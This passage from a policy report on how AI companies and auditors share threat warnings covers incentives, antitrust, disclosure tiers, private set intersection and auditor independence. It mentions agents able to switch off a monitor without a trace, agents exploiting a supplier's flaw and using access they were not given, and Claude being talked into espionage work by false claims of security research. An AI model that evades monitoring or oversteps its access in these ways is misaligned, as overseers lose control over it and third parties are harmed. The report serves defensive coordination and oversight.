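which is more than it would get by sharing. So the threat of expulsion only works if members have a reasonable chance of noticing silence, and a jailbreak that a company finds in its own tests may leave no trace that anyone else can see. Auditors could help here. An auditor who is already reading a company's test records could compare the flaws it found with the warnings it sent, and report whether it had kept its side of the agreement.

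Real companies are also less alike than A and B. A company with many users sees more attacks, so it probably shares more warnings than it receives. It may also gain customers if a rival has an embarrassing failure. But a disaster at one AI company could bring lawsuits and strict new laws for all of them. If avoiding that is worth more than 2 to the sender, it should send the warning even if it gets nothing back.

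Much of the risk in sending a warning is reputational and legal. A company that reports an attack on itself is often admitting that the attack worked. OpenAI has published a framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour even when it causes no harm, but Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) cautions that individual reports don't show how often a model fails. The public may still think worse of a company that reports 20 cases than of one that had 50 and reported none.

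A warning is also a dated record that the company knew about a flaw. If the flaw later harms a customer, the customer's lawyers will want to see that record. The Forum's May brief acknowledges that sharing soon loses its value if participants fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. In the table, if legal risk raised the cost of a warning from 2 to 6, each company would lose 1 even when both shared, so the channel would be pointless.

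The Forum also worries that telling other members about a problem could create a duty to report it to the government. It would like lawmakers to keep sharing between members separate from reporting to the government, so that companies can discuss near misses freely. That is reasonable for near misses, but a company shouldn't be able to avoid a legal duty to report a serious incident by discussing it with its rivals first.

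Privacy also makes sharing difficult, because the best evidence that someone is misusing a model is often what that person typed. An account name or payment detail would help other companies recognise a banned user who opens a new account with them. But the company that holds this information may have promised its customers confidentiality, and some of the people it suspects will be innocent. It can remove some of the detail before sharing, but this makes the warning less useful.

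### Antitrust

Competition law forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts can treat an exchange of sensitive information as evidence of such an agreement. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is unlikely to be a problem, since it doesn't affect prices or output. A joint decision about how to respond is riskier. If several companies agreed to delay their models until they had fixed the jailbreak, customers could argue that the companies were restricting supply. If the companies all cut off a customer they suspected of distillation, the customer might call it a boycott.

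A lawsuit in September 2026 made the antitrust worry more concrete, though it wasn't about threat sharing. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

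Most of the antitrust experts questioned by the US Chamber of Commerce for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance looks like the better choice for threat sharing. The Forum's members already exchange warnings without an exemption, and a broad one could protect talks about prices or release dates that have little to do with safety. Regulators could publish examples of information they would let companies share, such as the technical details of a jailbreak or a list of attackers' network addresses. However, guidance doesn't stop private customers from suing, so a company's lawyers may still be cautious about sharing information that regulators would accept.

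### The law that protects cyber-threat sharing

In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private organisations share cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures with one another or with the federal government. It protects them from liability for specified kinds of monitoring and sharing, and exempts such exchanges between private companies from antitrust law.

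The act was not written with frontier AI in mind. A jailbreak may well count as a cyber-threat indicator, because the definition includes methods of defeating a security control. A finding that a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus probably doesn't, because it doesn't involve an attack on a computer. The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, therefore seems to have the weakest legal protection.

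Even this protection is temporary. Congress has extended the act for short periods, first to 30 January 2026 (FDD, 2026) and then to 30 September. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives the current expiry date as 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill. Renewal is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

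The uncertainty matters even if Congress renews the act in time, because building a sharing system takes years and a company's lawyers can't promise that warnings sent next spring will still be protected as they are now. CNAS notes that the administration's plans for AI security rely heavily on the voluntary cooperation that the act makes possible.

The Department of Homeland Security replaced a council where companies and officials discussed threats to essential services. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the new version omits the liability protections that industry valued most. In November, the president's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but it announced no new protection.

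### Does sharing work in cybersecurity?

The US government has tested voluntary sharing on a large scale through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA service that companies and government agencies use to exchange threat indicators from computer to computer. The homeland security department's inspector general reported in 2024 that use of the service had fallen to its lowest level since 2017. The number of indicators shared had dropped by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

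In an earlier report, from 2020, the inspector general criticised the quality of the indicators and blamed this partly on how few participants contributed their own. This is the free riding in the payoff table. The 2015 act was in force throughout, so legal protection was evidently not enough to make organisations contribute. The effect of a single agency's departure also suggests that a channel with many members may depend on very few of them.

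These figures measure activity, which is an imperfect guide to usefulness. Attackers can change a network address in minutes, so a million old addresses may be less useful than one clear explanation of a new attack method. Meserole similarly asked for channels to favour "signal rather than volume".

The Forum has some advantages over the government's service because it has only six members. Each can get a rough idea of who contributes, and a warning about a new jailbreak is likely to be relevant to all of them. But like the government's service, the Forum depends on a few contributors, and it has published less about its performance than the inspector general has about the service's. The evidence from cybersecurity is therefore a reason to doubt that large, open-ended schemes will work on their own, but we can infer little from it about small groups like the Forum.

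### Can an auditor pass on a warning?

METR has staff inside Anthropic and is also working with OpenAI. Suppose it found that agents at one company could switch off a monitor without leaving a trace, and suspected that the other company's monitor had the same flaw. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, METR couldn't tell the other company without the first one's permission.

Leaving out the first company's name wouldn't help much, because an auditor with only two or three clients can't hide which one a warning came from, particularly if people know where its staff have been working.

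If the flaw is in a supplier's product, a company can report it to the supplier, who can fix it for everyone. After OpenAI's agents exploited a flaw in a JFrog product, for example, OpenAI reported it to JFrog. But if the flaw is in how companies train or monitor their models, there may be no supplier to tell.

The auditor could also test the second company's monitor for the same weakness. If the test found it, the auditor would have its own evidence from the second company and could report the weakness there. This is easiest to defend when a competent auditor might have run the test anyway. If the idea came entirely from the first company's secrets, running the test could breach the agreement, and the choice of test might reveal what the auditor had learned.

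METR's spring report on four companies is an example of a slower way to share threat information. Each company approved what METR could publish, and all four could then read about weaknesses in the industry's safeguards. This works for general lessons, but approval took too long to warn others of a flaw that someone might exploit the same week.

Companies and auditors would do better to settle the question before the audit starts. Each company could agree that if the auditor finds a serious flaw likely to affect others, the company has, say, seven days to warn them itself. After that, the auditor could send them a warning containing only what they need to protect themselves. The Forum's nine permitted uses could limit what the recipients do with it. The agreement should cover only serious flaws, because staff who expect the auditor to repeat everything will tell it less.

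Companies and evaluators have reportedly discussed a ban on working at two companies at once, which would make this harder. If the ban covered only individuals, an auditor could still have one senior person outside both teams receive reports of serious flaws and decide whether to use the clause. If it covered whole organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute might be better placed to notice shared flaws, since it tests models from several companies and doesn't depend on them for income. But it too needs their consent for much of its access.

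## How can a warning be shared without giving away the attack?

Even a warning that contains only what its recipients need may help an attacker. A company can't easily test a fix for a jailbreak without seeing some version of it, and anyone else who got hold of that version could use it straight away. But if the sender leaves out too much, the recipient learns only that something is wrong.

The sender can give different readers different amounts of detail, and publish more once the affected companies have fixed the flaw. It can also send something other than the attack, such as a program that detects it.

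### One flaw, three warnings

Suppose a company discovers that disguising a request in a certain way gets it past the filter for dangerous biology, and that the same disguise works on two rivals' models. This flaw is invented, but a company that found a real one could write three warnings like these:

| | Public notice | Alert to other AI companies | Restricted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | Safety and security teams | A few named people working on the fix |
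| Contents | The kind of safeguard affected, the products and dates, how serious the flaw is and whether there is a fix | Also the general kind of disguise, signs of it to look for in logs, and a temporary defence | Also the exact requests, the settings they need, and details of any accounts that used them |
| What readers can do | Update a product or question a supplier | Search their logs and switch on the defence | Reproduce the flaw and test a fix |
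| Damage if it leaks | Very little | A skilled attacker might work out the rest | Anyone could use the attack |

The alert is the hardest to write because even a general description may save a skilled attacker most of the effort. For example, an attacker who learns which of 50 kinds of disguise works can skip the other 49. The sender can reduce this risk by favouring details that only a defender can use, such as signs to look for in a company's logs, which attackers can't normally read. The model's harmful replies could help an attacker, and a recipient rarely needs them, since the fact that the model answered is usually enough to show that the filter failed. The sender can therefore often leave them out of even the restricted file.

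Sending every warning to everyone would work badly even if nothing leaked. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a vaguely designed scheme can overwhelm its members with reports that lack context, and still fail to reach the people who need a particular warning because nobody is assigned to receive it. Each company therefore needs someone responsible for reading alerts, even on weekends.

### The Forum's tiers for biology tests

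The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from 2025, applies a similar idea to test results. It sorts what a company learns from a biology evaluation by who should see it:

| Tier | Readers | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question, field of biology, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
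| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full descriptions of how someone might cause harm, detailed methods and results, and how testers boosted the model's abilities |
| 3 | Those who need it to make a decision, such as the developer and sometimes the evaluator or a security agency | Ways to exploit a specific model, biology training data and private test sets |

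For example, a company would publish one sample question from a private benchmark but remove the name of the virus. The results can move many items to a stricter tier. Naming the models tested is normally good practice, but not if the test found a serious, exploitable flaw in one of them.

Under these rules, most details of the invented flaw would belong in tier 3. The company could tell trusted networks that someone had got past a filter, but not on which model or how. It could share more after fixing the flaw, or after a set time such as 12 months. The Forum's members have since exchanged whole collections of jailbreaks, so they seem to share more freely than the tiers allow, at least outside biology. The time limit suits closed models better than open-weight ones, because people will still be running copies of a flawed open model after 12 months.

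Many of the experts wanted to make public how testers boosted a model's abilities, but there was no consensus, so the Forum put this information in tier 2 and suggested that companies might publish the number of hours spent. Readers need at least that number to judge a report that testers found no dangerous ability.

Some experts also wanted more openness when a company claims that its model lacks an ability. If tests show that the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This precaution is sensible, but it gives the public the least evidence about the most worrying models. Attackers could also infer from a report unusually lacking in detail that a model is worth trying.

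### Labels for passing a warning on

Once a warning has gone out, the sender depends on the recipients not to spread it. A British government agency devised the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) in the early 2000s so that senders could mark how far each document may travel. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains the current labels:

| Label | Who else may see the information |
|---|---|
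| TLP:RED | Nobody beyond the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | Also the organisation's clients, if they need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | Others in the same community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

AI companies could easily misapply some of the definitions. "Clients" are those who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, so a company that receives an AMBER warning may not share it with everyone who uses its chatbot. If the sender of a GREEN warning doesn't define the community, recipients may assume it means the whole cybersecurity field, which is too many people to trust with a working jailbreak. At a meeting, anything a speaker doesn't label counts as CLEAR.

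The company with the hypothetical flaw would label its public notice CLEAR. AMBER+STRICT would suit the alert, but if the company sent it through a sharing group, the group's managers would need permission to forward it to members, which plain AMBER wouldn't require. The restricted file could be RED, as long as the company named everyone who would work on the fix, because an engineer who received it couldn't show it to a colleague who wasn't on the list.

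Recipients of an AMBER+STRICT warning may use it to protect outside organisations without showing them the document. For example, an AI company could add a filter that protects all its customers without telling them what prompted it.

CISA cautions that the labels are not legally binding and don't affect freedom-of-information laws, so a RED label alone wouldn't stop a journalist from getting a copy from a public agency. The labels also cover only who may see a warning, while the agreement between the Forum's members limits what they may do with it.

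### Indicators and techniques

Computers can exchange simple indicators without a person having to read a document. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing service uses two open standards for this, according to a CISA alert that Vulners reposted. STIX is a format for describing indicators and defensive measures, and TAXII is a way for one machine to send them to another. A STIX record might give a malicious network address, the dates the record covers and how confident the sender is. The recipient's firewall can then block the address automatically.

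This makes sharing large volumes practical. Brown (2026) reports in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that Trinity Cyber, the security company where Brown works, sends several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group through which security companies share intelligence. Trinity Cyber also receives research before it is made public, which gives the company time to prepare before attackers can read the findings.

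The format works well for anything a computer can match exactly, but a jailbreak may still work after someone rewords it. Even in ordinary hacking, exact traces may go out of date faster than they used to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until the products missed it. A warning that lists only the old file's hash can't identify the rebuilt version.

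Attackers probably change their techniques less often than their files. MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of these techniques, gives defenders a shared vocabulary for describing attacks. Anthropic used it to classify 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

A technique can be fairly safe to share. For example, the Russian group kept its access by registering its own devices in victims' systems. A defender who knows this can look for unfamiliar devices, and an attacker who reads it gets an idea but no working tool. However, someone has to turn the description into a search.

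### What Anthropic's espionage report left out

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) drew complaints that it omitted details defenders need. It described a group that used Claude against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

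The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who rated Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value" because it gave defenders no indicators. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint and added that existing products can detect the techniques involved.

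The critics were right about the public document, which lists no account names, network addresses or file hashes. But Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had sharing agreements. Outsiders can't judge how useful those indicators were. Defenders without an agreement had only the public report, unless Anthropic contacted them as victims.

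The addresses of the attackers' servers would have been more useful to share than hashes of their tools. Any organisation could have searched its old logs for the addresses and perhaps discovered that it had been a target. Hashes would have helped little and caused many false alarms, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that legitimate security testers also use. By November the attackers knew that Anthropic had banned their accounts, so publishing the addresses would probably have done little harm unless investigators were still watching those servers.

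Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more specifics, including prompts, code samples and the points where the AI failed. Whether the report gave those specifics is a better test of it than whether it had indicators, though the prompts would also help people copy the attack. Anthropic did publish general descriptions of some of what Easterly wanted. The hackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own, sent several requests a second, and had to check Claude's results because it sometimes made up credentials. Another AI company could look for this behaviour on its own platform, but a bank couldn't do much with the information.

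Anthropic has since shared more details about hacking cases. Its September 2026 report includes indicators for several of them, such as network addresses and the IDs of Telegram groups the attackers used. For five biology cases, Anthropic withheld the countries, institutions, specific biological agents and research techniques. It explained that the people involved were working scientists, that it was not claiming they meant harm, and that naming them could put them at risk.

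It is reasonable to treat network addresses and experimental details differently, because an address helps defenders and reveals very little to other attackers, while details of an experiment might help someone repeat it. Other AI companies can still act on a warning that leaves the experiment out. In one of the five cases, a platform for researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The competitor mainly needed to know that it was receiving those requests and how to recognise the platform's traffic.

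### Sending a detector or a test result

A company can sometimes share a defence against an attack instead of describing the attack. In the invented case, it could train a small classifier on thousands of disguised requests and give the classifier to its rivals, who could run it on their own logs without seeing any of those requests.

A rival that receives the classifier would need to know how often it raises false alarms. Suppose the rival handles ten million conversations a day, of which 50 use the disguise. If the classifier catches 90% of those but also flags one innocent conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, and only 45 will be real. The rival could use the classifier to choose conversations for a closer look, but not to ban people automatically.

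An attacker could also use a leaked classifier. If it misses one variant in 20, someone with a copy can expect to find one that gets through after about 20 tries, and no company will see the failed attempts. The sender could keep the classifier on its own servers and let rivals query it, but the rivals would have to send their customers' conversations to the sender.

The company could also report only a test result. It might try the disguise 50 times on a rival's model and tell the rival that 20 attempts worked. The rival would learn how urgent the problem was and could ask for another test after each attempted fix. This would be slow, and the rival might block those 50 requests without fixing the underlying weakness. The rival could also find the requests in its own logs. To keep the requests secret even from the rival, the companies could run the test inside a secure enclave. A zero-knowledge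 proof could in principle show that a working attack exists without revealing it.

Some groups plan to share defences more widely. The Frontier Model Forum wants to give people outside its membership safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Muncaster reports that SAFE, the exchange that an Nvidia-led alliance proposed in August, might publish reusable tests, detection rules and recommended settings. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told Muncaster that failures by AI agents often have no signature to match, because an agent may behave differently each time. A useful test would therefore need to run the agent many times and measure how often it fails.

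### Why hashing a phone number hides so little

Two AI companies may want to know whether they have banned the same person without showing each other their lists. They could exchange hashes of the phone numbers on the banned accounts, which might seem safe because nobody can run a good hash function backwards. But the recipient can run it forwards on every possible number. There are at most ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, and at a billion hashes a second, trying them all takes

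10,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds.

The recipient then looks up each hash it received to find the original number. Trying all of the about 4.3 billion possible IPv4 addresses, the older kind of internet address, takes less than five seconds. Email addresses are more varied, but someone could start with the huge lists that criminals have leaked. Hashes work better for malware files and model weights because nobody can list all the possible files.

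Adding a secret key before hashing keeps outsiders from guessing, but both companies need the key to compare their lists, so it doesn't protect them from each other. A deliberately slow hash function helps a little. If each hash took a tenth of a second, trying every phone number would take one processor about 32 years, but 10,000 rented processors could finish in 28 hours. A company that wanted to check for one particular person's number would need only one guess.

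### Comparing lists in secret

Private set intersection lets two companies find the items on both their lists without showing each other the rest. One method relies on the fact that raising a number to one power and then another gives the same result in either order:

(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a

A small example uses remainders after division by 23. Company A has the items 2 and 3 and a secret exponent of 3. Company B has the items 3 and 4 and a secret exponent of 7. Each company raises its items to its secret exponent and sends the results to the other, which raises them to its own exponent.

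| Owner and item | After the owner's exponent | After both exponents |
|---|---|---|
| A's 2 | 8 | 12 |
| A's 3 | 4 | 8 |
| B's 3 | 2 | 8 |
| B's 4 | 8 | 6 |

For instance, A turns its 3 into 3^3 = 27, which leaves 4 when divided by 23. B then calculates 4^7 = 16,384, which leaves 8. After both exponents, A's list is {12, 8} and B's is {8, 6}. Only the 8 matches, and if B returned A's numbers in their original order, A knows that the shared item is 3. (The 8s in the middle column match only by chance, because the companies used different exponents to get them.)

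With numbers this small, B could try every possible exponent. Real systems first convert each phone number or email address into a large number, and they use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to work out the exponent. This prevents the ten-second attack, because B can't apply A's secret exponent to a guessed phone number.

Some information still leaks. Each company learns the length of the other's list unless they pad the lists with dummy items. A match also reveals that the other company has banned that person, who may be innocent.

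More seriously, B can enter guesses as false items. If it adds the phone numbers of 500 journalists to its list, any match will reveal that A has banned that journalist. With a limit of 10,000 items a day, B would need about 2,700 years to test every phone number, but it could test the 500 journalists in one run. The companies could agree to enter only accounts they had banned, and let an auditor check a sample of the entries against the ban records.

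The method also finds only exact matches. After Anthropic banned the platform that served researchers in blocked countries, its operator returned within days and within weeks was using accounts registered to new identities. Comparing old email addresses would not have found those accounts, although comparing payment cards might have if the operator had reused one.

### One flaw in many models

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publishes once there is a fix or an agreed date arrives. This gets much harder when a jailbreak works on a dozen companies' models. The finder may not know whom to contact at each company, and if one company publishes its fix early, attackers can work out how to attack the others.

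A trusted intermediary could manage this. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988. For an AI flaw, a coordination centre might work as follows:

1. It reproduces the flaw on several models, to check that the first result wasn't a fluke.
2. It finds out who else has the flaw, including companies that run another developer's open model.
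3. It sends each of them the version of the warning it needs, without the finder's name if the finder prefers.
4. It sets one date for publication, and tests the fixes with new variants of the attack before then.

The centre could reach small companies that don't belong to the Forum. But it would hold many working attacks, and hackers look for this kind of material. Anthropic reports that one extortionist appeared to research targets by collecting submissions to bug-bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws. The centre should therefore delete each working attack once it is no longer needed for testing.

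It would also have to decide how many companies to tell at once. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaking the details before there is a fix. With five companies, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 50, it is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

This is a reason to begin with the companies that can protect the most people. But waiting is dangerous if attackers already know about the flaw. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Once attacks like these have begun, the centre should warn everyone at once, because by then secrecy mostly protects the attackers.

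Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may do little extra harm, because users can remove the model's refusals anyway. But the centre should first check whether the same jailbreak works on closed models.

Flaws in AI agents are harder to track than software flaws, which get public identification numbers so that two companies can tell whether they are discussing the same one. Krell told Muncaster that there is no such number to publish when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have had. SAFE's draft calls for prompt notice to affected organisations, but those organisations may also need a standard way to describe what the agent did.

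### Protecting the people who find flaws

Companies often learn about flaws from people they don't employ. An independent researcher reported the bug in METR's web page, for example. But someone looking for a jailbreak usually has to break the product's terms of service. The company could close the researcher's account or sue, and in some cases the researcher might have to worry about hacking laws. A researcher who fears this may say nothing, or post the jailbreak anonymously, giving companies no time to fix it.

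A company can reduce this fear with a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow certain rules. The rules might require them to report privately, leave customers' data alone and wait an agreed time before publishing. But one company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies. A researcher testing a jailbreak on six companies' models needs six promises, and the companies' rules may conflict. It would be simpler if all the companies accepted one set of rules from a coordination centre.

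Companies also have good reason to be suspicious of people who say they are testing security. The hackers in the 2025 espionage campaign persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms. The extortionist who collected bug-bounty submissions claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that were also extortion victims.

Protection should therefore depend on what researchers do, and registering their accounts before they start would help. But if they registered with the company they were testing, it could turn away its critics or give their accounts stronger safeguards than ordinary users get. The GAO's covert tests of four chatbots were informative partly because the platforms didn't know who was asking. Researchers could instead register with the coordination centre, which would tell a company who owned an account only if the company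 was about to ban or sue that person.

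## Who should pay, license and check the auditors?

Auditors need a company's goodwill to see its internal records, whereas the GAO's covert testers could work without it. At present, the company usually chooses these auditors, negotiates their terms and can end their access. This gives them a reason to be lenient, even if nobody pressures them.

### The parts of independence

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still have other ties to it. The company or one of its rivals might own part of the evaluator. The evaluator's staff may have worked at the company, hope to work there, or have friends or spouses there. The evaluator may also need the company's permission for its next project.

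Evaluators differ most over money. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, although it uses the companies' models for free. Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It doesn't let its pay depend on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows paid evaluations, though Transluce had done none by November 2026. Transluce accepts donations from AI companies' staff, and in 2025 Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees 6%.

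A ban on paying by result removes the crudest pressure, but an evaluator that sells its services still wants the next contract. An evaluator that depends on donations has to keep its donors happy, and a few donors support much of the field. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the links around the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, *Funders*, published by the benchmarking group Epoch AI, lists over $34 million from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving since March 2025. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, according to Gyges.

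These links could bias reports in either direction. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer reassuring reports, while a charity worried about human extinction might prefer alarming ones. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the top companies. Other critics have attacked evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded a lot of AI safety work.

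The Forum has written a standard for independent evaluations, called AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds several gaps in it. AEF-1 includes a question about whether evaluation staff currently work for the company or its direct competitors, but not about whether they used to or are about to. One of METR's evaluators was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the autumn assessment of that company, and METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

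AEF-1 also bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but the standard should cover cases where a competitor controls the evaluator. American cardiology associations sensibly let an expert with ties to a competing drug maker discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected.

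These gaps would be easy to close. Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between companies and auditors. That would help, but it would make it harder for auditors to hire qualified staff, because many people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do so at a company that builds one.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and considers METR's social ties to AI companies the most serious problem. METR discloses that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the legal standard for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Curi adds that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of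 OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

Gyges points out that free use of a model is worth a lot of money. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving had funded that programme, and Coefficient's former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient tacitly meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. Gyges also objects that METR is too small and that Anthropic can end METR's access at will, which Gyges considers the least of the problems.

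METR has taken some precautions against conflicts of interest. Barnes, its founder, sold all her OpenAI equity. Its policy is for staff to write down possible conflicts and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". METR's *Updates* reports that donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so METR doesn't need the companies' money.

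METR's best defence is that it has publicly criticised Anthropic. It said that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early-warning threshold. A captured evaluator would be unlikely to say either. Gyges is also criticising the role Dario Amodei described more than any role METR claimed for itself. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

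This defence is limited because readers can see the criticisms METR published, but not any that it softened or dropped. Until recently, Anthropic also had formal control over some of METR's unpaid work. METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could edit METR's summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could also have vetoed an October review, but they say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions.

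Gyges is right that METR is small and lacks authority, but goes too far in saying that it was never meaningfully independent. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, while Anthropic employs thousands. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which seems worth doing. METR could also use some of its $71 million to pay for the public models it uses.

### An experiment with polluting factories

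The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when auditors stop depending on the businesses they audit (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit from a firm they hire and pay. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, but taking all the required measurements at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

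On paper, the system already had strong safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half for a reformed system that ran for two years:

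1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks were unannounced.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

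Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The reform cut the share of false reports by 80%, to about 6%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group, and the dirtiest factories had made the largest cuts.

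Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Back-checks alone would do little if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Without back-checks, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

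### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported differently when someone other than the company being audited chose and paid them, and there is no obvious reason AI auditors would be immune to pressure from their clients. But changing who chooses and pays the auditors may fix less in AI, since nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results.

Back-checks would suit many AI tests. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model. If the auditor had softened ten results, the chance that none of them would be rechecked is

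0.8^10 ≈ 11%.

Random assignment would be harder. The Gujarat experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but only a handful of organisations could currently review a frontier AI company in depth, and some of them have ties to that company or to a rival. If a lottery chose between three auditors, each would have a good chance of returning to the same company soon, and so would still have some reason to stay on good terms with it. The company would also have to show its secrets to people it didn't choose. The organisers could let it reject one candidate for a stated reason, such as a tie to a competitor.

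Accuracy is also harder to define for AI audits. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, but Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Two competent auditors could disagree honestly, or agree because they had used the same bad test. Paying them to match a back-check would give them a reason to guess the second team's findings. Tying pay to accuracy therefore makes sense only for repeatable tests. For broader judgments, a second team could read the same evidence and publish any disagreement.

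Gujarat's factories probably cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them, in the worst cases by cutting off their electricity. More truthful AI audits will have less effect if nobody can act on their findings.

Money shouldn't be a serious obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. If six companies each had a $1 million audit every year and back-checks added 20%, the fund would need $7.2 million a year. METR's donors committed about ten times that in six months. The companies could pay through a compulsory levy, so none could withhold its share after a bad report.

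### Comparing the designs

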